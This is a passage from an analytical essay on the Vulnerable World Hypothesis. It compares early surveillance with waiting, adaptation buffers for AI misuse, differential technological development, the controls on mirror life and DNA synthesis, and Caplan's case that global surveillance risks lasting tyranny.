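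Uncertainty alone does not settle whether to act early. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied how people should use something that may cause damage later, when science will gradually reveal how serious the damage is. Expecting to know more makes flexibility more valuable, which favours holding back today, but it also weakens the reason to hold back, because people will be better able to respond later. In their model, scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's attitudes to risk meet a particular condition. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that the familiar advice to preserve more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis.

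The precautionary principle, which appears in some treaties and national laws, is often taken to favour early action. Gollier and Treich's *Precautionary principle* describes it as the view that the prospect of better science should not justify delaying preventive measures. The article also warns that interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence for purposes such as demagogy and protectionism. The same could happen with surveillance, because an agency that wants more power or a company that sells cameras stands to gain from a danger that nobody can rule out.

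Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes two more specific principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. Under the first principle, a government could take a middle course between building everything now and merely waiting. It could fund detection research, train staff and draft laws, which would shorten the build time later without yet watching anybody. The second principle is harder to apply, because permanent tyranny is also a worst case.

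### A model of early and late building

A slightly fuller version of the earlier inequality also includes the losses a society may suffer later if it waits. The numbers are invented for illustration.

As before, *p* is the chance that a vulnerability appears, *e* is the chance that the system would prevent the catastrophe, and *C* is the full cost of the system, including the expected harm from abuse. The loss from the catastrophe is now *D*. The meaning of *q* is reversed, so it is now the chance that there is enough time to build the system after the danger becomes visible. The table shows the expected loss in each case.

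| Choice | No vulnerability: chance 1 − *p* | Vulnerability, enough warning: chance *p*·*q* | Vulnerability, too little warning: chance *p*·(1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build early | *C* | *C* + (1 − *e*)·*D* | *C* + (1 − *e*)·*D* |
| Wait | 0 | *C* + (1 − *e*)·*D* | *D* |

The two choices differ only in the first and last columns. If we weight each column by its chance and subtract one row from the other, building early is better when

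*p*·*e*·(1 − *q*)·*D* > *C*·(1 − *p*·*q*)

The left side is the expected loss that building early would prevent but waiting would not. The right side is the expected cost that waiting avoids, which is slightly less than *C* because a society that waits will sometimes have to build the system anyway.

Suppose *p* = 0.1, *e* = 0.8 and *D* = 100, so *C* is a percentage of the loss from the catastrophe. If the warning has an even chance of being long enough (*q* = 0.5), building early is worthwhile when *C* is below about 4.2. If the chance is 90 per cent (*q* = 0.9), *C* must be below about 0.9.

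On the same figures, even a small risk of abuse could make building early a mistake. Suppose cameras and staff cost nothing, and the only drawback is a chance of permanent tyranny, which would be as bad as the catastrophe. Building early would then be a mistake if this chance were above 4.2 per cent at *q* = 0.5, or above 0.9 per cent at *q* = 0.9. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the chance that precisely.

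In the model, the early and late systems work equally well, which leaves out one of the main reasons to wait. Suppose that a system built before anyone understands the danger has only a 40 per cent chance of stopping it, while one built afterwards still has an 80 per cent chance. If *q* = 0.5 and nobody can improve the early system, both choices prevent the catastrophe 40 per cent of the time, so building early is not worth any extra cost. If engineers could upgrade the early system for free as soon as the danger became visible, the early system would be worth building at a cost of up to about 2.1. The case for building early therefore depends heavily on how easily a general system could be adapted.

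It also assumes that the system costs the same whenever a state builds it. A crash programme might be more expensive and more abusive, as Bostrom fears. But a society that waits incurs this higher cost only if the danger appears with enough warning, so the effect is fairly small. If building late cost three times as much, the highest acceptable cost of building early would rise from 4.2 to 4.7 at *q* = 0.5, and from 0.9 to 1.1 at *q* = 0.9. However, a late system would run for fewer years, which would reduce its total expense and the opportunity for misuse.

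The model also leaves out other benefits of building early. One system might protect against several vulnerabilities, and it might reduce ordinary crime. The acceptable *C* rises in proportion to *D*, so anyone who counts the loss of all future generations will accept a much higher *C*, but they should also count the future generations who might live under a permanent tyranny. The model also omits any effect that surveillance and stronger governance might have on *p*, for better or worse.

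Perhaps the most important omission is that people can prepare while they wait. Suppose that *C* is 4 and that better forecasting and faster institutions could raise *q* from 0.5 to 0.9. For a society that plans to wait, this improvement would be worth about 3 units, or three-quarters of the cost of the whole system. Supporters of waiting should therefore want to spend a good deal on getting more warning and using it well.

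### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes this kind of argument about artificial intelligence in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She shares much of Bostrom's worry. Advanced AI could make it easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, some people will try to do these things, and a single success could be catastrophic. But she does not think the answer is to keep such AI out of their hands indefinitely.

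Her argument depends on how AI capabilities spread, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe with a simple model. A developer spends money on computation to train an AI model. Hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance the operations produce. If *H* stands for the hardware and *A* for the algorithms,

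performance = *A*(*H*(investment))

The cost of training a program to a given level of performance can fall very quickly. Training one to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

This has two effects. A developer with a small budget can eventually do what once required a large one, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer with a large budget can also do more than before, which is the performance effect. Suppose a dangerous capability appears above some level of performance. The biggest spenders reach it first, companies with moderate budgets reach it later, and eventually individuals can afford it too. By then the biggest spenders may have moved well ahead. In this model the danger spreads to everyone, but it first appears in a few places where people can study it.

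Toner calls the gap between the most advanced AI models and the widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She contrasts two policy targets, the frontier and a fixed capability. The frontier is whatever systems are most advanced at the time, and governments can follow it by watching a few developers with enormous computing clusters. A fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage, gets harder to control every year because the necessary computing keeps getting cheaper. She says a capability that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a powerful laptop only a couple of years later.

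Toner illustrates the problem by imagining that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium as technology improved. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and enrichment plants. Eventually, they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. The scenario is close to Bostrom's "easy nukes", but Toner concludes instead that if a permanent ban would need surveillance of everybody and would still fail, people should use the time before the capability spreads to make attacks less damaging.

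Toner suggests preparing for AI-assisted hacking by training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new defensive software with the best available AI, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For bioweapons, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, and improving the detection of outbreaks. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not a specialist in either field. Many of the measures would also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics, so the money would not be wasted if the feared attack never came.

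In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability can close again when a technology makes it practical to keep the damage within acceptable limits. Toner's strategy is, in effect, to try to have that protection ready before the vulnerability opens. This means responding later, but still before most people can use the dangerous capability.

Developers and governments can lengthen the useful period by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping the most advanced models private for some months or years. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation begins sooner. Toner thinks both are worthwhile. In 2025 she judged that the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun.

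### When a buffer does not help

A buffer provides warning only if someone notices the capability and tells the people who need to prepare. Pilz and colleagues caution that developers who do not test rigorously may miss some dangerous capabilities until their models are widely available. A company might also notice a capability and keep quiet for commercial reasons. The researchers therefore recommend that governments require the largest developers to evaluate their models and share what they find. These rules would have to be in place before the dangerous capability appeared, so even this version of waiting needs some advance monitoring, though of a few companies rather than the public.

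A buffer can also end suddenly. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable equipment can run it, and nobody can take it back. Spies or criminals might also steal parameters that a developer meant to keep private. Toner adds that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking, leaving little or no buffer for the new capability.

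Some dangerous capabilities may not appear first at the developers who spend the most. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins. It needed about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI developed in the same year. A specialized tool that helped people design pathogens might also need little computing from the beginning. The expectation that danger will appear first at a few rich developers is therefore more reasonable for general-purpose AI than for biological tools, and it may not hold for discoveries outside AI. In the "easy nukes" scenario, for example, a physics student could discover the method first.

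Even a long buffer helps little if nobody uses it. Toner says that using one well would take several large and urgent projects, and she admits that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure might be extremely difficult. If several new dangers arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she would be pessimistic about our chances. How long real buffers have lasted is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between capabilities.

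Defence must also be possible. In cybersecurity, a more advanced AI model might find and repair weaknesses before attackers with an older one could exploit them. Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. People would then have to test, manufacture and distribute any cure, while the attacker would need to succeed only once. Some defences would also bring back the privacy problem. Protecting people from manipulation by AI, for example, might require software to monitor their private communications.

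For these reasons, Pilz and colleagues do not rely on adaptation alone. They think governments may have to stop a capability from spreading if it strongly favours attackers or if defending against it would be too invasive. Because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities these will be, they recommend preparing in advance the means to restrict them, including moratoria on particular areas of research.

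## The case for controlling dangerous research at its source

Whether a society builds surveillance early or waits for evidence, it lets the research go ahead and prepares to deal with the results. It can also control the research itself by deciding which projects to fund, which to delay and who may buy the materials. The moratoria that Pilz and colleagues want to keep available are one example.

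### Mapping technologies before anyone reaches them

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, asks why anyone should wait for a threatening technology to appear before regulating it through surveillance and policing. The three features of Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition (weak policing, weak global governance and diverse motives) matter only after such a technology has been discovered. Ćirković thinks invention is itself semi-anarchic, and that making it less random would reduce the danger at the source.

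Ćirković proposes a "metatechnological map", similar to the technology trees in strategy games, where a player has to discover some technologies before others. Researchers would chart possible technologies, work out what each depends on, and assess every branch for its risks and protective uses. Governments could then suppress the most dangerous branches, though he thinks the map would be worth having even if they did not.

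He therefore argues that drawing balls blindly from an urn is a crude model of how technology develops, though it may suit a philosopher's thought experiment. Engineers develop, test and improve their inventions in steps, and can usually explain each step in terms of existing technologies. He would rather identify the black balls before anyone draws them, and leave them in the urn.

Bostrom had partly anticipated this. He admits that choosing which technologies to develop first makes little sense if nobody can predict the colour of any ball. He therefore suggests that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, and that some are tied together with elastic, so that pulling out one drags others along. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors, all reaching in for gold and glory. The crowd is a problem for Ćirković too, because even with a map, anyone can still reach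 for a ball that others have agreed to leave.

Ćirković also objects to Bostrom's remark that giving up technology "in its general form" looks very unpromising. He argues that repairing a car looks equally unpromising to someone who knows nothing about its tens of thousands of parts, yet a mechanic manages with a rough idea of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. But mechanics learn from cars that have broken down, and nobody has yet seen an invention destroy the civilization that made it. Bostrom was also referring only to stopping all invention, so the two disagree less than the exchange suggests.

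Ćirković would draw the map using "exploratory engineering", which works out what known physics allows and what humans might plausibly build. He also points to existing forecasting methods, such as patent analysis and surveys of experts. One family of methods, already tried in the aerospace industry, scores technological alternatives against several conflicting criteria and allows for imprecise scores. The simplest version multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. This kind of scoring could help a government rank dangers already listed, but finding ones nobody has thought of is a different task.

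### Surprises and attackers

Ćirković considers the objection that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map. If nobody has predicted a technology, its links to existing knowledge are probably weak. Some dangers may also be social, such as a technology that gradually distorts public debate, and these would be even harder to model. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concedes that such examples do not prove a map is feasible, but puts the burden of proof on the sceptics.

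The same history also counts against the map. If experts often fail to see what is possible, the experts drawing it will probably leave some dangerous technologies off. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Even a detailed map of future weapons drawn by people like him would have left out the atomic bomb.

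Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. If they learned enough chemistry, they would discover that a little oxygen and an intense spark could start one that spread across the sands and consumed everything in its path. Until then, the idea would seem absurd. They could not identify the danger without first acquiring the knowledge needed to cause it.

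That makes a detailed map an information hazard, much like Szilard's warning to his colleagues in "easy nukes". Nielsen compares this to folk tales in which saying a demon's name summons it. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but refused to describe it. Nielsen reports that a physicist who read the interview then worked out the design, though plutonium remained hard to get. Nielsen adds that early warnings about artificial intelligence seem to have inspired several people to found what are now leading AI companies.

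The mapmakers could keep their work secret, but the earlier calculation about secrets would apply to them too. They could instead publish a coarse map that identifies dangerous lines of research without explaining how to complete them. A funding agency needs little more information than that to turn down a grant. A coarse map would still give attackers a hint, and would be useful mainly where the dangerous goal is easy to name and hard to achieve.

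### Changing the order of discoveries

Even if a society can't foresee every technology, it may know enough about some to influence which comes first. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up that of protective ones, a principle he calls *differential technological development*. Ideally, protection arrives before the danger, or otherwise as soon after it as possible. This could help even if humans will eventually invent everything, because the order would still matter.

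He would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, because a cheaper or more compact process would make it easier for new countries to build bombs. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that. He also opposes work on bioweapons and on forms of geoengineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate. But he would speed up the development of better ways to monitor disease outbreaks and detect secret weapons programmes.

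A hypothetical example shows how shortening the gap between a dangerous technology and protection against it could reduce risk. Suppose the technology will arrive in 10 years and adequate protection in 18, with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between them. The total risk over those eight years is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34 per cent. If governments delay the technology by three years and bring the protection forward by three, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk falls to about 10 per cent.

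But protection may be much harder to develop than the weapon, and Bostrom warns that attackers might keep the advantage even once technology is fully mature. If protection never comes in the same example, a three-year delay would reduce the risk over the next 50 years only from about 87 to 85 per cent. Bostrom still thinks a short delay can help, partly because civilization may be getting better at handling dangerous inventions. He does not think differential development alone can deal with a lasting vulnerability.

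### Buterin's defence-first version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, made the idea more political in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls his version "d/acc", where *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and *acc* stands for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, provided they don't give a central authority more power.

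Buterin thinks the two aims support each other. Free societies survive more easily where defence is easy. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect a country that leaves much power to its cantons. Better defence can also remove a reason for coercion. Governments have less need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers if computers are secure, and less need to restrict people who might spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

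His programme covers sturdier infrastructure, protection against disease, computer security and tools for judging information. To protect against disease, he recommends cleaner indoor air, wastewater monitoring, rapid tests, and vaccines that laboratories around the world can make from published instructions. In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months. Widespread air filtering slows it, and about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive.

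The arithmetic is plausible for some diseases. If each infected person would normally infect four others and filtering halves that, each infects two. If 60 per cent of infected people then infect no one, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. But if each person would normally infect ten others, the same measures leave the average at two and the outbreak keeps growing.

Buterin quotes the description of the "freedom tag" in Bostrom's Panopticon as an example of the centralized control he wants to avoid. He objects that the people in charge are often a source of danger themselves. He points to government-funded research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, though its origin remains disputed, and to the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne.

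He is also reluctant to slow research down. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that even the effects of the world wars look small on a chart, and he thinks delaying such progress by a decade would be extremely harmful. A country that holds back may also fall behind one that cheats. He accepts that restraint sometimes works and considers nuclear non-proliferation a success so far, but he does not expect it to work forever.

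The 2023 essay is therefore mostly about speeding up protection. Buterin is encouraged by air pollution and the ozone layer, where one generation of technology caused a problem and people deliberately used the next to repair it. In both cases, people had time to see the damage and respond, which a black ball might not allow. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, including biological weapons, appear much easier to build than to defend against. They favour preparing the means for an international halt to advanced AI development.

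By 2025, Buterin had found a similar criticism persuasive. If dangerous AI were only a few years away, there would be no time to build all the defences, and his first essay had offered no specific plan for slowing AI down. He therefore added two measures. The first is legal liability for people who use, offer or develop harmful AI, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. Holding owners liable would give everyone a reason to secure their computers, but it would also make some victims of hacking pay for the damage. The second, for use if liability proved too weak, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He calls both stopgaps because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

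### Who would pay for protection

Protective technology also needs buyers. Nielsen points out that much of safety is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little. Suppose better ventilation costs a building's owner $100, saves him $40 and saves his neighbours $200 by reducing the spread of disease. Installing it would benefit the neighbourhood, but the owner would lose $60. A dangerous product has the opposite problem, since its maker collects the revenue while other people bear much of the risk.

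Bostrom addresses his advice to researchers, funders and legislators who care altruistically about the long term. Nielsen does not want safety to depend on altruism alone, and he thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin has explained how to make protection profitable. In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen treats supplying enough safety to keep up with technology as part of the central problem of the century.

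One standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm a product does to others. Nielsen suggests that governments might tax AI companies this way, much as they tax carbon. He sees a difficulty in taxing harm that may come later, rather than harm that has already happened. Scientists can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody knows the expected damage from a line of research that might lead to a black ball. A tax would also discourage any large benefits that the models behind the research may bring to people who do not pay for them.

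Buterin would rather fund protection directly. He notes that his dislike of central control makes the funding problem worse, because companies often make money by controlling something, and free, open technology is harder to sell. He has helped develop ways for large groups to decide which public projects deserve money. In the latest method, jurors compare two projects at a time, since people are poor at judging large totals. In one well-known study, participants offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. People may misjudge risks to civilization in the same way.

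### Mirror life

Scientists have already tried to stop research towards creating *mirror life* before it produces anything dangerous. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism with these forms reversed. Nobody has made one, but laboratories have made individual mirror molecules for decades. Some of these could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

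In December 2024, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They were concerned that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists once had the long-term goal of making such an organism but changed their minds after studying the risks. They estimated that making one was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

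They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless convincing evidence emerged that the organisms would not be exceptionally dangerous. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі* reports that they also asked funders to make clear that they would not support such work. Most of the field, including research on individual mirror molecules, could continue.

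The danger of mirror bacteria is a prediction, since nobody has any to test. An immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) thought the discussion had neglected the immune system's capacity to respond and the many drugs that might work. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on a Russian-language news site, reports that British scientific advisers were also uncertain, because a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Mirror bacteria would also find fewer nutrients they could use. These doubts are a reason to study the risk further, which can be done without building the organism.

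The scientists then took the warning abroad. Researchers called for international action at a meeting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, according to Euro2day's *Βακτήρια-καθρέφτες απειλούν να εξαφανίσουν τη ζωή στη Γη*, which draws on a Financial Times report. Meetings followed in Manchester and Singapore, including a conference at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reports.

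RAND, an American research institute, published a strategy in July 2026 to prevent the creation of mirror life. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND rejects a wait-and-see approach in this case because there may be few reliable early signs and the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. RAND also considers secrecy unworkable, since the materials and skills are available around the world. It recommends openness, shared risk assessments and early cooperation with China, because an agreement among American allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

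Restraint is easier with mirror bacteria than it was with nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that when experts raised the alarm about nuclear weapons, states already had them and gained a strategic advantage from them. Mirror bacteria do not exist and appear to offer few benefits. RAND is less sure that everyone will agree, and warns that some people may reject the evidence of danger, expect to control the risk, or hope to gain a weapon.

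Research with stronger supporters has been harder to restrain. In June 2026, the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall asked whether making mirror organisms would address a serious threat, whether suitable experts had weighed the risks and benefits, and whether researchers could minimize the dangers. They concluded that nobody should make the organisms. In *More tedium to call out*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson agrees but complains that the two have long defended "gain-of-function" experiments, which give pathogens new or enhanced abilities. He argues that many of those experiments would fail the same test. Researchers in that field voluntarily paused work before the government introduced rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, which describes a 2024 American policy on overseeing such work.

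For mirror life, the main restraint in late 2026 still appears to be the scientists' recommendation. In June 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will government agencies in the U.S., EU, or UK classify mirror biology* asked forecasters whether any of those governments would bring the field under their rules for research with both peaceful and harmful uses by the end of 2030. In autumn 2026, The Economist was still urging countries to agree not to fund mirror organisms and to monitor orders for unusual biochemical components. РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that US government documents now mention mirror organisms and that the White House may be preparing limits, but the report is thin and unconfirmed, and it describes possible limits rather than a ban.

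### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA needs controls other than a ban because so much ordinary research depends on it. A scientist can send a genetic sequence to a company and, as Buterin notes, receive the DNA within five days. The company is well placed to check for misuse. It can check who the buyer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose (*customer screening*), and compare the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins (*sequence screening*). These checks affect only people who order DNA.

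The American rules have worked mainly through research funding. In 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA and for makers of benchtop machines that produce them. Federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, but it did not require every supplier to screen orders, and it did not bind buyers without federal funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

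British guidance published in October 2024 set out how suppliers should screen customers and sequences, but compliance was voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty, but the European Parliament and the member states still had to approve it. So at the end of 2025, no general law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union required every supplier to screen.

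Voluntary screening has the weakness that Nielsen describes. A careful company pays for staff and software, and may lose impatient customers, while everyone shares the benefit. An attacker can look for a company that does not screen. A national law could remove the advantage that careless companies have, but a supplier in another country might still fill the attacker's order.

Bostrom's idea of leaving DNA synthesis to a few monitored providers goes further. It would make the controls harder to avoid, but it would also create the kind of central chokepoint that Buterin distrusts. The providers would know what every laboratory was working on, and a government could use them to shut out researchers it disliked. Even so, this would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera.

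### How far the two cases reach

Both cases show that societies can act before a disaster without watching the whole population. In each, experts could describe the danger in advance and identify a few places where controls might work, such as research funders, specialized laboratories and DNA suppliers. Ćirković fears that oppressive surveillance would itself create more attackers, so he would have particular reason to prefer such controls.

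The cases are weaker evidence that early control succeeds. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium by late 2026, but the scientists who issued the warning had not expected anyone to manage it so soon. Early control won't be properly tested until the work is cheaper and a laboratory thinks it could succeed. It also depends on there being few places to apply it, which may not last. Once the necessary equipment is common, screening orders and refusing grants will stop fewer people.

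These are also cases that people foresaw, so they provide little evidence about discoveries nobody has imagined. In the "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard needs no grant that a funder could refuse, and a government would have to question almost every hardware shop customer to screen the ingredients.

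## The case against standing surveillance, and what it has cost

If a discovery is like "easy nukes", controls on research cannot contain it, and the remaining choice is whether to watch everyone. Some people would still refuse, because they think a worldwide system of surveillance and enforcement could itself be the catastrophe. Survivors of a black ball might be able to rebuild, but a tyrant who captured such a system could use it to stay in power permanently.

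### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan makes this case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He uses "totalitarian" to mean governments that try to remake human nature and need terror on a huge scale to do it. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million.

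These 110 million deaths are less than a tenth of the 1.2 billion that would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation today. A world regime as deadly as the Khmer Rouge, under whom a quarter of Cambodians died in about three years, would exceed that threshold. But Caplan's case depends mostly on how long a future regime could last. The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long, and he asks whether that was inherent to such regimes or an accident.

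He thinks it was largely an accident. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while millions starved. Their systems softened because their successors were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can try to prevent this by shutting out the rest of the world, as North Korea has done, but then it stops learning from other countries and may fall so far behind that they can overthrow it at little risk.

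A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its subjects would also have no other country to flee to. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* emphasizes this danger. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, could be almost as stable.

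He worries less about surveillance than about brain scans, genetic screening for obedience, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely. He says better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but probably would not make it last longer, because after Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep people afraid. He thinks the main threat to such a regime is secret sceptics inside the ruling party, and he doubts that cameras would expose them.

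This may underestimate what the Panopticon could do. A secret sceptic who hopes to change the system has to sound out colleagues first, and that would be very dangerous if every private conversation were recorded. Still, if Caplan is broadly right, global governance is the more dangerous half of Bostrom's remedy. If a hundred democracies each ran their own Panopticon and one became a tyranny, there would still be 99 others to compare it with, whereas a single world authority would leave none. However, Bostrom's argument requires every country to take part, even unwillingly, and anyone strong enough to compel them all may be close to a world authority already.

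A captured system might also be bad at the task it was built for. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan accepts that such states can be very effective against problems they take seriously, as when Stalin made nuclear weapons the Soviet economy's first priority. A world tyranny might therefore suppress a known weapon but miss a new one because nobody dared to report it.

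### Putting a number on tyranny

Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least that long. He also says how his estimate would change under different conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate in 2008) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
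| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, but governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

Caplan admits these figures are guesswork. Taken at face value, they mean that uniting today's countries under one government would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of a thousand years of tyranny. If such tyranny would be as bad as the disaster a world government is meant to prevent, unification would have to reduce the chance of that disaster by at least as much to be justified. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he worries that exaggerated fears of doom will persuade people to unite the world, and that unification will be the greater threat.

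Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the current international order does. Caplan replies that any world government would begin democratically but could still turn totalitarian. Nobody has evidence either way, because there has never been a world government.

Hanson thinks Bostrom should have looked for new drawbacks, and genetic screening of party officials is an example. Hanson had also not seen data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive, and he quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend. Past trends are weak evidence about a black ball, which would be a sudden break from them. But without a strong trend, the case for surveillance depends on a danger nobody has yet observed, while tyranny has many precedents, though none on a world scale.

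### Acting in the name of humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are concerned about powerful states that already exist. They respond to Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar who proposed making humanity's survival a goal of security policy. They use securitization theory, according to which calling something a threat to survival is a political act that makes exceptional measures seem legitimate. Other nations can object that their interests differ when a government invokes national security, but a government that claims to protect humanity claims to speak for them too. Hobson and Corry fear that "a global security elite" would then pursue its own interests while posing as everybody's protector.

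Bostrom compares a country that refused surveillance to a state harbouring pirates, and the comparison shows how this could happen. It is reasonable if one person in that country could kill billions. But a powerful state could make the same accusation against a country it disliked for other reasons, particularly if the evidence was too dangerous to publish.

Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a condition that might allow some future harm. The distinction affects how long emergency powers last, because a government can give up its wartime powers when the war ends, but no event could show that there were no more dangerous technologies left to discover.

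Hobson and Corry's article is mainly conceptual. They mention a history of violence committed in the name of humanity and civilization without examining any case in detail, and they describe Bostrom as advocating extensive exceptional measures, although he gives no overall verdict on them. Ćirković thinks they have misunderstood Bostrom. He reads Bostrom as proposing measures that increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. That is a fair defence of Bostrom's paper, but in practice some official would have to judge the size of the threat, and Hobson and Corry ask whose interests that official would serve.

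### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom's answer to the charge of totalitarianism is that a careful project begun in calm might forestall a worse one begun in panic.

Whether this would reduce the risk of tyranny depends on four guesses. Let *r* be the chance of a crisis in which a government without a surveillance system would build one in a panic, and *b* the chance that the hasty system would lead to lasting tyranny. Let *a* be the chance that a careful system, built in advance, would lead to tyranny without any crisis. Finally, let *s* be the chance that the government would respond to the crisis by stripping the careful system of its safeguards, which would make it as dangerous as the hasty one. Ignoring small overlaps, building the careful system reduces the risk of tyranny if

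*a* < *r* × *b* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such a crisis in the next fifty years, a 30 per cent chance that the hasty system would end in tyranny, and a one in three chance that the safeguards would not survive. The careful system must then have less than a 2 per cent chance of becoming tyrannical on its own over those fifty years, or about one in 2,500 each year. If it would also prevent half the crises, the limit rises to 2.5 per cent.

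Bostrom's reply therefore requires a panic to be fairly likely, and a hasty system to be much more dangerous than a careful one. It also requires the safeguards to hold when people are most frightened, which is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. A government that already had the Panopticon would only have to change the rules, while one with no cameras would need years to install them, and the public might calm down in the meantime. Technical safeguards might make the rules harder to change, but the people who began the project would not be the ones in charge when the crisis came.

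The calculation also leaves out the less careful copies that other countries might build, each of which would bring its own chance of tyranny.

### The Ye Wenjie effect

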